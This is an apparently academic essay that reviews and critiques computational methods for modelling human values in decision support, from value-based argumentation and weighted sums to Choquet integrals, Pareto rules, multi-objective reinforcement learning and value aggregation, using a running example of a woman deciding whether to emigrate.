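Morgan and Wyner's review of 57 articles, selected from 399 search results, shows how common these methods are. In 36 of the articles, values are objects or states, as in Bench-Capon's framework and the transition systems. Twelve use functions that return a number, four represent values by numbers or weights, and four represent values only implicitly. A few articles belong to more than one group. Sixteen of the 57 deal with dialogues between parties. The counts describe a fairly small field, since the search terms included "value-based argumentation", 16 of the articles came from one workshop, and Bench-Capon was an author of eight.

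Few of these systems use the relations between Schwartz's values. Morgan and Wyner cite five articles in connection with his theory, but name only two that use all ten values along with their compatibilities and conflicts, one by Oliva-Felipe and colleagues and the other by Karanik and colleagues. They warn that using only some of the values may make the theory less effective.

Bench-Capon's framework does not represent these relations. If B promoted stimulation, which is next to self-direction on the circle, instead of tradition, the program would do the same calculation. The attack between A and B exists because Mira can't both leave and stay, so the framework can represent a conflict within a choice without assuming any general opposition between values. This is an advantage here, because general opposition is an unreliable guide to particular choices. The disadvantage is that someone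 has to enter every attack, or every plus and minus sign, by hand.

The most common limitation that Morgan and Wyner found was complexity, especially for systems that would have to compare many possible outcomes in real time. The second most common was that researchers had either designed a system for one application or described it abstractly and left later work to test its usefulness. Morgan and Wyner recommend building realistic dilemmas and data so that researchers can compare methods on the same problems. They also ask whether a person's preferences among values should stay fixed or change with the situation.

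In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared one model with data from the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Experiments in 15 small-scale societies found average offers between 26% and 58%. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave agents value profiles for three ways of life: solitary, cooperative and based on commercial exchange. They report that the predicted offers and refusals were very close to the real ones. However, the profiles drew on the results they were meant to predict, because the anthropologists who ran the experiments had already suggested that cooperation and exchange explained the differences between societies.

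### How much of each value is at stake

A ranking ignores how much an option promotes or demotes each value. Suppose the only course open to Mira abroad has a rigid timetable and compulsory lodgings, so leaving scores 0.55 for self-direction and staying scores 0.5. For tradition, leaving still scores 0.1 and staying 0.9. If self-direction ranks first, the program still accepts A, and Mira gives up 0.8 in tradition to gain 0.05 in self-direction.

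The labels in a transition system have a similar problem. Deferring raises self-direction from 0.4 to 0.5 and leaving raises it from 0.4 to 0.9, but both get a plus sign. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use such signs to solve a puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river. At one point he can make progress by taking either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog because this also promotes friendship. By the same reasoning, Mira should defer, whichever value she ranks first, because deferring promotes both values and demotes neither. But if her present life scored 0.6 on both values, deferring would demote both and she should reject it. Her three options and her priorities would be the same in both cases, so the method's advice can't be right both times.

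One reply is to treat different amounts of a value as different values. The model of the river puzzle ranks a small setback to progress separately from a large one, and the model of the ultimatum game sorts offers into more than half, exactly half, less than half, and nothing. Mira could rank a large gain in self-direction first, followed by a large gain in tradition, a small gain in self-direction, and a small gain in tradition. Her gain of 0.05 in self-direction would then rank below a large gain in tradition, as it should.

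Splitting values into large and small versions works for a few values, but someone has to decide where "small" ends, and two almost identical options on either side of the line may get different verdicts. It also increases the number of possible rankings. If each of Schwartz's ten values is split, and large always outranks small for the same value, the number rises from 3.6 million to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

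Before the ranking applies, people can also argue about how much a goal promotes a value. One critical question is whether the goal promotes the stated value at all, so Mira's father could deny that a course with compulsory lodgings does much for her independence. In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) let the system record such disagreements about what counts as promoting a value. If her father wins, A loses its claim to promote self-direction, and if he loses, A keeps that claim in full, however small the gain.

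A third reply is that people can rank values separately for each decision. In the road-safety example, the ranking allows intrusions on privacy to save lives but not merely to make motorists obey speed limits. Mira could likewise put tradition first when she has so little independence to gain. I expect many people reason like this, but Schwartz's questionnaires measure priorities that hold across situations, and a ranking that changes with the stakes does not. The program couldn't take such a ranking from Mira's survey answers or reuse it for her next decision.

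Defenders of rankings can also question the numbers in the objection. Nobody has measured Mira's independence to within 0.05, so people using a program that needs such figures will have to guess them. If one option is much better on the more important value and slightly worse on the other, a ranking gives a sensible answer without such figures.

Rankings work less well when several lesser values are on the same side. Suppose that arguments from tradition, benevolence and conformity all attack A, and Mira ranks self-direction just above each of them. The program tests the attacks one at a time, and all three fail. Mira can't combine them into one stronger argument because, as *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) notes, each argument in the standard framework relates to only one value. *Preference based argumentation: arguments supporting multiple values* removes that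 restriction by comparing sets of arguments and deriving preferences between single arguments from those comparisons. Someone must still decide whether the three values together outweigh self-direction. Mira's ranking of the four values isn't enough to decide this, so she would have to say how much each one counts.

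## Weighing values that interact

A weighted sum lets several less important values together outweigh a more important one, which a simple ranking can't do. The program multiplies each option's score on a value by that value's weight and adds up the results:

U(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a)

Here fᵢ(a) is how well action *a* serves value *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that value. Designers usually scale the weights to add up to 1, which turns Mira's priorities of 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.533 and 0.467. Leaving then scores 0.533 × 0.9 + 0.467 × 0.1 = 0.527, deferring scores 0.500 and staying scores 0.473, so on these figures Mira should leave, by a narrow margin.

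The weighted sum also gives a sensible result for the course with compulsory lodgings, where staying scores 0.687 and leaving scores 0.340. Under a ranking, Mira had to leave for that course, giving up a lot of tradition for slightly more self-direction.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a weighted sum and learns each agent's value system from its preferences and behaviour, so the weights don't have to come from a questionnaire.

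A weighted sum assumes that each value counts independently. Raising self-direction from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.213 to an option's total, whether the option scores 0.1 or 0.9 for tradition. This assumption can fail when values overlap. Suppose that staying serves both tradition and conformity. Both values involve putting social expectations before one's own wishes, so adding their full weights counts that shared concern twice. The assumption also fails when qualities are worth more together than separately. An employer who needs French contracts translated wants someone who knows both French and law, and has little use for someone who knows only one.

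### Weights for groups of values

A fuzzy measure, written μ, gives a weight to every group of values as well as to each single value. It must meet three conditions: the empty group weighs 0, all the values together weigh 1, and adding a value to a group never lowers the group's weight. In a weighted sum, the joint weight of tradition and conformity is the sum of their separate weights. A fuzzy measure can make the joint weight smaller than that sum if the two values overlap, or larger if they are worth more in combination.

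The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses these weights to turn an option's scores into a single number:

1. Sort the option's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply the lowest score by the weight of all the values, because the option serves every value at least that well.
3. Take the increase from that score to the next one, and multiply it by the weight of the group of values that reach the higher score.
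4. Repeat this up to the highest score, and add the results.

With two values, this comes to

C(a) = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × μ(value with the higher score).

If the weight of every group of values equals the sum of its members' weights, the Choquet integral equals the weighted sum. An option with the same score on every value keeps that score whatever the weights are.

Giving each group of values its own weight requires 1,022 weights for ten values and 524,286 for nineteen, not counting the empty group and the full set. Mira could not supply that many, so designers need a formula that produces them from a few numbers.

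Sorting the scores also requires comparing them across different values, which the weighted sum doesn't. For example, 0.9 for self-direction has to count as more than 0.1 for tradition. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) points out that one cannot assume such a common scale when the criteria differ in kind. It develops a version of the theory without that assumption, in which the order between levels of different criteria follows from the model itself. Most value-based programs simply score everything from 0 to 1 and sort. Doubts about whether values share a common scale therefore count more against the Choquet integral than against the weighted sum.

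### Coefficients taken from the circle

Karanik and colleagues applied this method to Schwartz's values in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024). Their model combines how important each value is to an agent, how much an action promotes each value, and how the values interact. It represents the interactions with a fuzzy measure and uses the Choquet integral to calculate the agent's alignment with each action.

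Karanik and colleagues illustrate the model with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they use to calculate how well different decisions align with an agent's values. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The game suits a model of value conflict because a player's own success can conflict with the other player's welfare. Such an example can show that the calculation works, but not that people combine their values in the same way.

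Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, start from another model by Karanik's group, which had ten values and only counted promotion. They use Schwartz's 19 values, let actions demote values too, and add software that estimates these effects from text. They calculate a group's weight, before scaling, by adding up the importance of its members and then adding a term for each pair:

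weight of {v₁, v₂} = w₁ + w₂ + ic × w₁ × w₂

The interaction coefficient, *ic*, depends on where the two values are on the circle:

| Position of the two values | Coefficient | Effect on the pair's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite groups, such as power and universalism | +0.25 | More than the sum |
| Adjacent groups | 0 | Equal to the sum |
| Same group, such as power and achievement | −0.25 | Less than the sum |

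Hedonism, face and humility lie between groups. They get −0.25 with values in both neighbouring groups and +0.25 with values in the other two.

Dividing ten values into 19 can stop the formula from giving a fuzzy measure, because adding a value to a group can reduce the group's weight. Suppose someone gives full importance, 1, to six values around the conservation group. Adding the sixth to the other five contributes 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the six together weigh less than the five. To avoid this, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez require the parts of an original value, such as personal and societal security, to have a combined importance of at most 1.

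### Mira's choice with interacting weights

Self-direction and tradition belong to opposite groups, so their coefficient is +0.25. If the calculation includes only these two values, the pair's weight is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.64. Dividing by 1.64 scales the pair's weight to 1, self-direction's to 0.488 and tradition's to 0.427. Leaving therefore scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.488 = 0.490.

The table compares this with the weighted sum, and with the result if the coefficient had been negative.

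| | Weighted sum | Coefficient +0.25 | Coefficient −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | **0.527** | 0.490 | **0.571** |
| Defer for a year | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 |
| Stay | 0.473 | 0.441 | 0.512 |

Mira's priorities and options are the same in every column, but she should defer when the coefficient is +0.25, and deferring is her worst option when it is −0.25.

A positive coefficient favours compromise because it moves weight from the separate values to the lower of an option's two scores. After scaling, self-direction and tradition have a combined weight of 0.915, and the lower score has the remaining 0.085. The lower score is 0.5 for deferring but only 0.1 for leaving or staying, so deferring benefits from this weight and the other two options hardly do. A negative coefficient does the reverse, giving the separate values a combined weight of more than 1 and the lower score a negative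 weight.

The prisoner's dilemma would show the same effect. In an invented example, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. The player's achievement score is their own points divided by 5, and their benevolence score is the partner's points divided by 5. If the player rates achievement at 0.9 and benevolence at 0.6, a weighted sum gives both mutual cooperation and exploitation 0.6. With an interaction of +0.25, cooperation stays at 0.6 and exploitation falls to 0.55.

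For Mira, the size of the coefficient matters as well as its sign. Deferring becomes best only above about 0.18, so if the designer had picked 0.15, the model would have recommended leaving. The recommendation also depends on the scale the questionnaire uses for her priorities. If the same answers came out as 0.4 and 0.35 instead of 0.8 and 0.7, a weighted sum would still recommend the same option, because its ranking depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The interaction term multiplies them, so it would shrink to a quarter of its size while the rest of the pair's weight only halved. Leaving would then score highest, at 0.508.

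### Whether the reason for the sign is a good one

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez justify the negative coefficient by saying that an agent who prefers one value in a group will probably prefer the others too. This is plausible if the values share content, as power and achievement do, because adding their full weights would count the shared part twice. They justify the positive coefficient by saying that an agent is unlikely to prefer both of two opposed values, so the two together should count for more than the sum of their weights.

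That reason doesn't justify the effect. It may be rare for someone to care a great deal about both independence and family custom, but we can't infer from this whether a person who does wants a bit of each. Few people love both opera and boxing, but someone who does might still prefer a whole evening of either to an hour of each.

The circle can also be read as supporting a negative coefficient. If pursuing either tradition or self-direction gets in the way of the other, a designer might expect a life containing both to be worth *less* than the sum. Mira would then be told to choose one life or the other. Both arguments start from Schwartz's claim that the two values are opposed, so that claim can't determine the sign.

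There are better reasons for a positive coefficient. Mira might feel that a life with almost no tradition would be badly incomplete, however free it was, and so accept somewhat less self-direction to avoid it. This preference would be particular to Mira, and she might feel the same about two neighbouring values. The doctor who divides her time between her sick brother and a refugee clinic may badly want to do some of both, but benevolence and universalism are in the same group, so the formula gives them a coefficient of −0.25, which favours neglecting one.

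### Adding demotion, and the simulated election

To handle demotion, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez calculate one Choquet integral for the values an action promotes and another for those it demotes, then subtract the second from the first. This changes the coefficient's effect when values conflict.

Suppose, as before, that Mira's present life serves both values at 0.4. Leaving then raises self-direction by 0.5 and lowers tradition by 0.3, staying does the reverse, and deferring raises both by 0.1. A weighted sum ranks the options as before, because measuring from 0.4 subtracts 0.4 from every total. With +0.25, however, leaving now ranks first again at 0.116, followed by deferring at 0.100 and staying at 0.067.

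The coefficient affects an option directly only if the option promotes both values or demotes both. Leaving promotes one and demotes the other, so the program never evaluates them as a pair, and the coefficient only shrinks the total slightly when the weights are scaled. The interaction between opposed values therefore makes almost no difference in the usual example of a value conflict, where an action serves one value at the expense of its opposite.

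Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested their program on a simulated British election. They used BERT, a language model they had trained further on labelled examples, to estimate which values a summary of each main party's ideology promoted or demoted. They then built a left-wing and a right-wing agent using published correlations between values and voting. The left-wing agent's alignment was 0.073 with Labour and 0.027 with the Conservatives, while the right-wing agent's was 0.064 and 0.092.

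They also created 100 slightly altered copies of each agent, and 98% of the copies voted the same way as the original, so small changes in priorities rarely change the vote. The result is weak evidence that the program represents voters well, because the researchers had built the expected politics into the original agents and never compared the copies with real people. They also didn't repeat the election with a weighted sum, so the results don't show whether the interaction coefficients improved anything.

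Another simulation gave 250 agents random priorities that followed the order of the circle. Agents who favoured self-transcendence tended to vote Labour, and those who favoured self-enhancement tended to vote Conservative. But the software had found values that the Conservatives demoted and none that Labour demoted, so agents without strong political leanings tilted towards Labour. This error in the estimated effects made more visible difference than any of the coefficients. The researchers acknowledge the tilt and recommend improving the detection of values.

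### Limiting the priorities an agent may hold

Opposition can also enter a program before anyone makes a choice, through limits on which priorities an agent may have. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2018), in *Simulations with Values*, give each of Schwartz's ten values an importance between 0 and 100 and impose two conditions. They set a constant, *c*, at 20:

- Neighbouring values may differ in importance by at most *c*, values two steps apart by at most 2*c*, and so on round the circle.
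- The importance of two directly opposite values must add up to between 100 − *c*/2 and 100 + *c*/2, so between 90 and 110.

An agent that gives universalism 70, for example, must give power between 20 and 40. The values are arranged so that stimulation is directly opposite tradition and security is directly opposite self-direction.

Mira's ratings are impossible in this model if it includes all ten values. Her 80 for self-direction requires at least 60 for stimulation, its neighbour, but her 70 for tradition limits stimulation to 40. With self-direction at 80, tradition could be at most 50. The model would also rule out the climber who keeps every religious holiday if she rated both stimulation and tradition highly.

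The evidence that the circle describes individuals' priorities gives some support to limits of this kind, but only as a tendency. Leaving out unusual people may do little harm if a researcher wants to simulate a village of typical ones, but a program that advises Mira shouldn't correct her answers on the grounds that people like her are rare. The limits also depend on which values the model includes. Heidari and colleagues' simulation has only power, universalism, self-direction and tradition, and it would allow Mira's two priorities because it leaves out stimulation and security.

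In the simulation, each value has a tank that drains by 5 units at every step and fills when the agent does something that serves the value. The agent attends to the value whose tank level is furthest below the value's importance, as a percentage of that importance. If both of Mira's tanks were at 60, self-direction would be 25% short and tradition 14% short, so she would look for something that served self-direction. After a while, tradition would have the larger shortfall and she would turn to that. This fits Schwartz's observation that people pursue competing values at different times, without calculating how much the two are worth in combination. It works better for repeated choices, such as how to spend an evening, than for a decision like emigration, because Mira can't alternate between leaving home and staying.

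The agents live in a fishing village, where they choose jobs, organise or attend events, and decide whether to donate to the council. Heidari and colleagues compared a village whose agents rated power at 80 and universalism at 30 with one whose agents rated them at 20 and 70. Agents in both villages rated self-direction and tradition at 50. Fishing counts towards universalism because it connects people with nature, so the first village had fewer fishers. Fewer fish meant fewer jobs in the local factory, so more people worked outside the village, even though they still valued self-direction and tradition equally. Changing the opposed values of power and universalism had affected the fish supply, which changed how people served self-direction and tradition.

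*Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) also starts from Schwartz's circle and treats values as needs that run down over time, so its agents serve their lower priorities as well as their highest.

Both simulations keep an agent's priorities stable, but Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) let circumstances change them in a model of water use (described on their project page, HPAI-BSC's *value-based-water-consumption*). Each agent ranks Schwartz's values, and each context has its own preferences. A context can lead an agent to change its ranking temporarily, but this takes more effort the more importance the agent gives to its values. For instance, an agent might put universalism above hedonism during a drought, then return to its usual ranking when it rains.

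Oliva-Felipe and colleagues found that some orders shifted more easily than others. They also report that adding preferences and contexts made the results more realistic, "as one would expect". Matching expectations is a weak test of realism, and comparing the results with water-meter readings would be a better one. Still, the model can distinguish a change in priorities from a compromise between values, which a fixed coefficient cannot. Mira may put tradition first during her father's illness and self-direction first a year later, without ever wanting an even mixture of the two.

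### Putting the conflict in the effects of actions

A program can also leave priorities and weights alone and represent a conflict only through the effects of each action. Mira's original table and Chhogyal and colleagues' definition of conflict both work this way. Two members of the water-use team later took a similar approach in *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), which uses the example of an automatic garden sprinkler with two values: keeping the garden watered and saving water. The values conflict because turning on the sprinkler both waters the garden and uses water, while leaving it off does neither. If the owner installed a rainwater tank, the program would need a new entry for the effects of watering, but nobody would have to revise how the two values relate in general.

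McKinlay and colleagues rank outcomes and values by partial orders instead of using interaction coefficients. A designer who thinks two values are incomparable can leave them unranked. A context, such as a change in the weather, can add or remove values, outcomes and priorities. The designer's main work is to specify how every option affects every relevant feature of the situation.

Software could do some of this work, but its estimates are still poor. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues tested their language-model system on 7,600 short texts that people had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported values that are correct with the share of values present that the system finds. Their system scored 0.328, and the best of its competitors scored 0.390. A BERT-based detector by Pina-Zapata, García-Rodríguez and Karanik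 scored 0.307. About 40% of the values it reported were correct, and it found about a quarter of those present.

De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues' system scored 0.54 for tradition but only 0.16 and 0.26 for the two kinds of self-direction. A program that relied on it would detect how Mira's leaving affects the shop's customs much more reliably than how it affects her independence.

Another problem with reading effects from text is that a text's support for a value may not match the effects of what it describes. The system rates how strongly a text supports or resists a value, using evidence such as emotional tone and repetition. A brochure for a new shopping centre may praise local tradition on every page, but the centre may still put Mira's family out of business.

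### Counting the conflict twice

One objection to combining these approaches is that the program then counts the same conflict twice. In Mira's table, leaving already scores very low on tradition. If the program also applies a coefficient because self-direction and tradition are generally opposed, leaving loses points a second time.

The objection is right about a coefficient based on the general opposition between the two values. That opposition is only a first guess about unfamiliar options, and the program no longer needs it once someone has worked out how leaving affects both values. The mistake is clearest if the designer knew only that leaving scored 0.9 for self-direction and used the circle to guess 0.1 for tradition. Applying +0.25 would then use the same assumption twice, first to give leaving a low score for tradition and then to penalise it for being one-sided.

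A defender can reply that the scores measure only what each option provides, while the coefficient measures how much Mira minds getting a lot of one value and little of the other. If she does mind, a program that ignored this would misrepresent her. I think this reply succeeds, but it means the coefficient can't come from the circle. The program would have to learn from Mira how she feels about lopsided outcomes, and two people with the same priorities could need coefficients with different signs.

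Limits on priorities don't count a conflict twice in this way, because they determine which agents exist, not how good an option is for any of them, but they do change how much the coefficient matters. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez used both the limits and the coefficient in the simulated election with 250 random agents. An agent who rates self-direction at 0.8 and tradition at 0.2 gets only 0.04 from the interaction term, compared with Mira's 0.14. The coefficient therefore matters most for people with two strong opposed priorities, who are exceptions to the circle's pattern and about whom it provides the least information.

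### What evidence could support a coefficient

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez give reasons for the signs of their coefficients but no data for the figure of 0.25. They use the same figure for every pair of values in opposite groups, although Schwartz and his co-authors warned that distances on the circle may be unequal. They use zero for every pair in adjacent groups, including universalism and tradition, the values that pulled Jewish teachers in opposite directions when they considered contact with Israeli Arabs.

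The same coefficients may not suit every country either. *Relations between higher order basic values* examines whether the four groups of values correlate positively or negatively, and whether this depends on a country's economic development. Even from a clear answer, a designer would learn only which priorities tend to occur together. Most of the evidence for the circle also shows only this.

Schwartz's study of Israeli students comes closer, because it looked at choices, and the effect of benevolence on cooperation depended on how much a student valued power. This apparent interaction is between a value in favour of cooperating and one against it, and the version of the Choquet integral with demotion doesn't treat such values as a pair. The teachers' answers could be modelled without an interaction term.

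A direct test would ask people to choose between balanced and one-sided options after rating their values. If Mira found leaving and deferring equally good, and the scores in her table were right, her coefficient would be about 0.18. Researchers could estimate coefficients from some of each person's choices and check whether they predicted the rest better than a weighted sum did. The test would need to include neighbouring values as well as opposed ones, because if people wanted balance just as much between benevolence and universalism as between self-direction and tradition, positions on the circle would not predict the coefficients.

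## Keeping values apart as separate objectives

A program can compare options by keeping a separate score for each value instead of first combining the scores into a total. With self-direction first and tradition second, Mira's scores are (0.9, 0.1) for leaving, (0.1, 0.9) for staying and (0.5, 0.5) for deferring. The program can then rule out bad options before anyone specifies how much each value counts, and it still has a record of what Mira would give up by choosing each remaining option.

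### Ruling out options without weights

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Suppose Mira could also take the course with compulsory lodgings, which scores (0.55, 0.1). Her original plan to leave is equally good for tradition and better for self-direction, so this course is not Pareto-optimal, and she can drop it whatever her priorities are.

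All three of her original options are Pareto-optimal. Leaving scores highest on self-direction and staying scores highest on tradition, so no alternative rules out either one. Deferring scores higher than leaving on tradition and higher than staying on self-direction, so neither rules it out.

The test eliminates fewer options as the number of values grows. If scores were random and independent, one option would beat another on every value in a quarter of comparisons with two values, but in only one of 1,024 with Schwartz's ten. Real scores are correlated because acts that serve one value often serve neighbouring values too, but a program with ten values will still usually need another rule to choose among the remaining options.

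### The compromise that linear weights never choose

The usual rule is a weighted sum. If self-direction gets weight *w* and tradition gets 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- Leave: 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w
- Stay: 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.8w
- Defer: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5

Leaving wins if *w* is above 0.5, staying wins if it is below, and all three options tie at exactly 0.5. Deferring beats leaving only if *w* is below 0.5 and beats staying only if *w* is above 0.5, so no weights can represent somebody who clearly prefers deferring to both alternatives.

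How good a compromise must be before weights can select it depends on the other options:

| Deferring's score on both values | Pareto-optimal? | Weights for which it wins alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Yes | None |
| 0.50 | Yes | None |
| 0.55 | Yes | *w* between about 0.44 and 0.56 |

On a graph with one value on each axis, a straight line connects leaving and staying. A compromise must lie beyond that line to score highest under some set of weights. Researchers call the set of Pareto-optimal options the Pareto front, and the options that weights can select make up its convex part.

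Tossing a coin between leaving and staying also gives Mira an average of 0.5 on each value, so a defender of weights can argue that she loses nothing if the program never recommends deferring. This is a good argument when the choice recurs, because the results even out, but a single toss leaves her with 0.1 on one of the two values.

### Worst-served values and minimum levels

Two other rules do select deferring. The first rates each option by its score on the value it serves worst, then selects the option with the highest rating. These ratings are 0.1 for leaving, 0.1 for staying and 0.5 for deferring.

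The second method sets a minimum for one value and then maximises the other. Suppose Mira requires at least 0.4 on tradition, the level her present life provides. Leaving falls below that minimum, and deferring is the better of the two remaining options for self-direction. An interaction coefficient of +0.25 led to the same choice.

The worst-case rule ignores Mira's priorities, so it would give the same advice if she hardly cared about tradition. It can also give up much of one value for a small gain in another. Between (0.5, 1.0) and (0.51, 0.51), it picks the second, gaining 0.01 in self-direction and losing 0.49 in tradition. Like the Choquet integral, it has to compare scores for different values.

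The minimum avoids that comparison, since the program compares an option's tradition score only with the minimum. The minimum doesn't need to be precise here either, because any minimum above 0.1 and up to 0.5 leads to deferring. Above 0.5, staying is the only option that passes for Mira, and above 0.9 no option passes, so the program needs a fallback. The rule suits values that people treat as partly non-negotiable, such as privacy in a decision about whether the government may read messages. Its weakness is that an option just below the minimum, with 0.39 for tradition, fails however much independence it offers.

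### Learning from several rewards

In the methods described so far, somebody supplies the scores. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the program a separate reward for each value. The program can then learn different policies, or rules for what to do in each situation, for different priorities among those values.

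Most of this work uses linear weights, partly because they suit decisions made in steps. Suppose a two-year plan gives Mira rewards of (1, 0) in the first year and (0, 1) in the second. Weighting each year's rewards and adding the results gives the same answer as weighting the two-year totals. With the worst-case rule, the answers differ. The lowest reward is 0 in each year, which adds up to 0, but the lowest of the two-year totals, (1, 1), is 1. A program that applied the rule to totals would have to track how much of each value it had already provided.

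Linear weights also depend on the units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel. A route through the city takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and a motorway route takes 2.1 and 1.2. The weighted totals are 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. If time were measured in units half as large, the totals would be 9.2 and 9.6, and a driver with the same weights would take the city route. A weight of 2 is therefore weak evidence of a person's priorities unless the units are fixed.

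The method in that paper first learns what promotes a given value from comparisons between pairs of journeys, each with a figure for how much better one journey serves that value. It then searches for weights on the values that would reproduce an agent's observed behaviour.

In a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, the method reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but did not always recover the weights they gave each value. One agent weighted sustainability at 0, comfort at 0.33 and efficiency at 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also used less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency usually favoured the same route, and the program couldn't determine from the routes how much weight the agent gave each. A person's choices reveal her priorities only where her values conflict. Even the successful estimates had the benefit of each simulated agent's complete policy,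 whereas real data would provide only a sample of journeys.

### Learning the priorities of groups

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to a population. They assume that people largely agree on what promotes each value but differ in how much each value matters to them. The program works as follows:

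1. Each person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, once for each value ("which was safer?") and once overall.
2. A neural network for each value learns rewards that reproduce the answers about that value. Everyone shares these rewards.
3. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall answers, then adjusts the weights and rewards and repeats the assignment.
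4. It tries out policies for the groups' weights, asks people to compare some of the resulting behaviour, and revises its estimates.

To relate rewards to answers, the program treats a larger difference in total reward as a stronger preference. If behaviours A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give 73%.

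The last step matters because a reward can fit all the recorded comparisons and still be wrong about unrecorded behaviour. A program that maximises such a reward may well behave in those unrecorded ways.

When choosing groups, the program also balances predicting each person's overall comparisons well against avoiding groups whose members would give nearly the same answers. A separate group for every person would achieve only the first aim.

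Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. Fifteen firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what, with five sets of weights among them. Twenty-eight car users weighed reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and comfort, with 14 sets among them. The table shows the share of new overall comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

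| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, with new questions during learning | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Groups, with recorded comparisons only | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Earlier method that does not learn groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The new questions clearly helped. Grouping added less in the car test, although the new method needed only four to six groups there, while the earlier method's evenly spaced weights produced five to nine. Learning what promotes comfort was harder, and the new method got only about 75% of comparisons about comfort right. In the firefighter test, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly on the Pareto front, though the rest were close to it. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy, so their different stated priorities did not change what the program did.

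These tests could not reveal this limitation of linear weights. The researchers gave every simulated agent linear weights and took the agents' policies from the convex part of the Pareto front, so no agent resembled a person who would rather defer than leave or stay. Given only that person's comparisons and Mira's fixed scores, the program would arrive at *w* = 0.5, where all three options tie, and classify the person as indifferent. The researchers recommend work on non-linear value systems, and they have not yet tested this sequential-decision method on real people.

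### Combining different people's priorities

Groups let a program serve people with different priorities separately, but a town has to adopt one energy policy. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for a single value system that is as close as possible to everyone's. If person *i* gives a value the rating rᵢ and has influence wᵢ, the program chooses the shared rating *s* that minimises

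(Σ wᵢ |rᵢ − s|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The number *p* determines how much large disagreements count. With equal influence, *p* = 1 gives the median, *p* = 2 gives the mean, and as *p* approaches infinity the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme ratings. Suppose that five of Mira's relatives rate the importance of tradition at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9:

| *p* | Shared rating | Average distance from it | Largest distance |
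|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

With *p* = 1, the result stays near the majority and the relative at 0.9 has little effect, but with *p* = ∞ it moves a long way towards that relative.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first rule utilitarian and the last egalitarian, because the last protects the worst-off member of society. But by their measure, the worst-off member is the person whose priorities are furthest from the shared ones. That could be a rich landowner with unusual views rather than the person who suffers most from the decision.

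They applied the method to survey data from 34 European countries, comparing religiosity with permissiveness. A figure above 0.5 means that religiosity comes first.

| *p* | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the order of the two values reverses between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞, population no longer matters, and 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. If Georgia had reported 1.0, this result would have risen to 0.61 while the median stayed the same, so the *p* = ∞ rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. The inputs are also crude, since each country's figure is the share of its citizens who call religion important, and someone who doesn't care about religion may not care much for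 permissiveness either.

The second data set came from 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, who divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Researchers used the answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. With *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness came first and protecting nature second, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. With *p* = ∞, a rule meant to include everybody, all five values tied at third place, which left the municipality with no priorities among them. They tied because third place is the midpoint whenever one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last.

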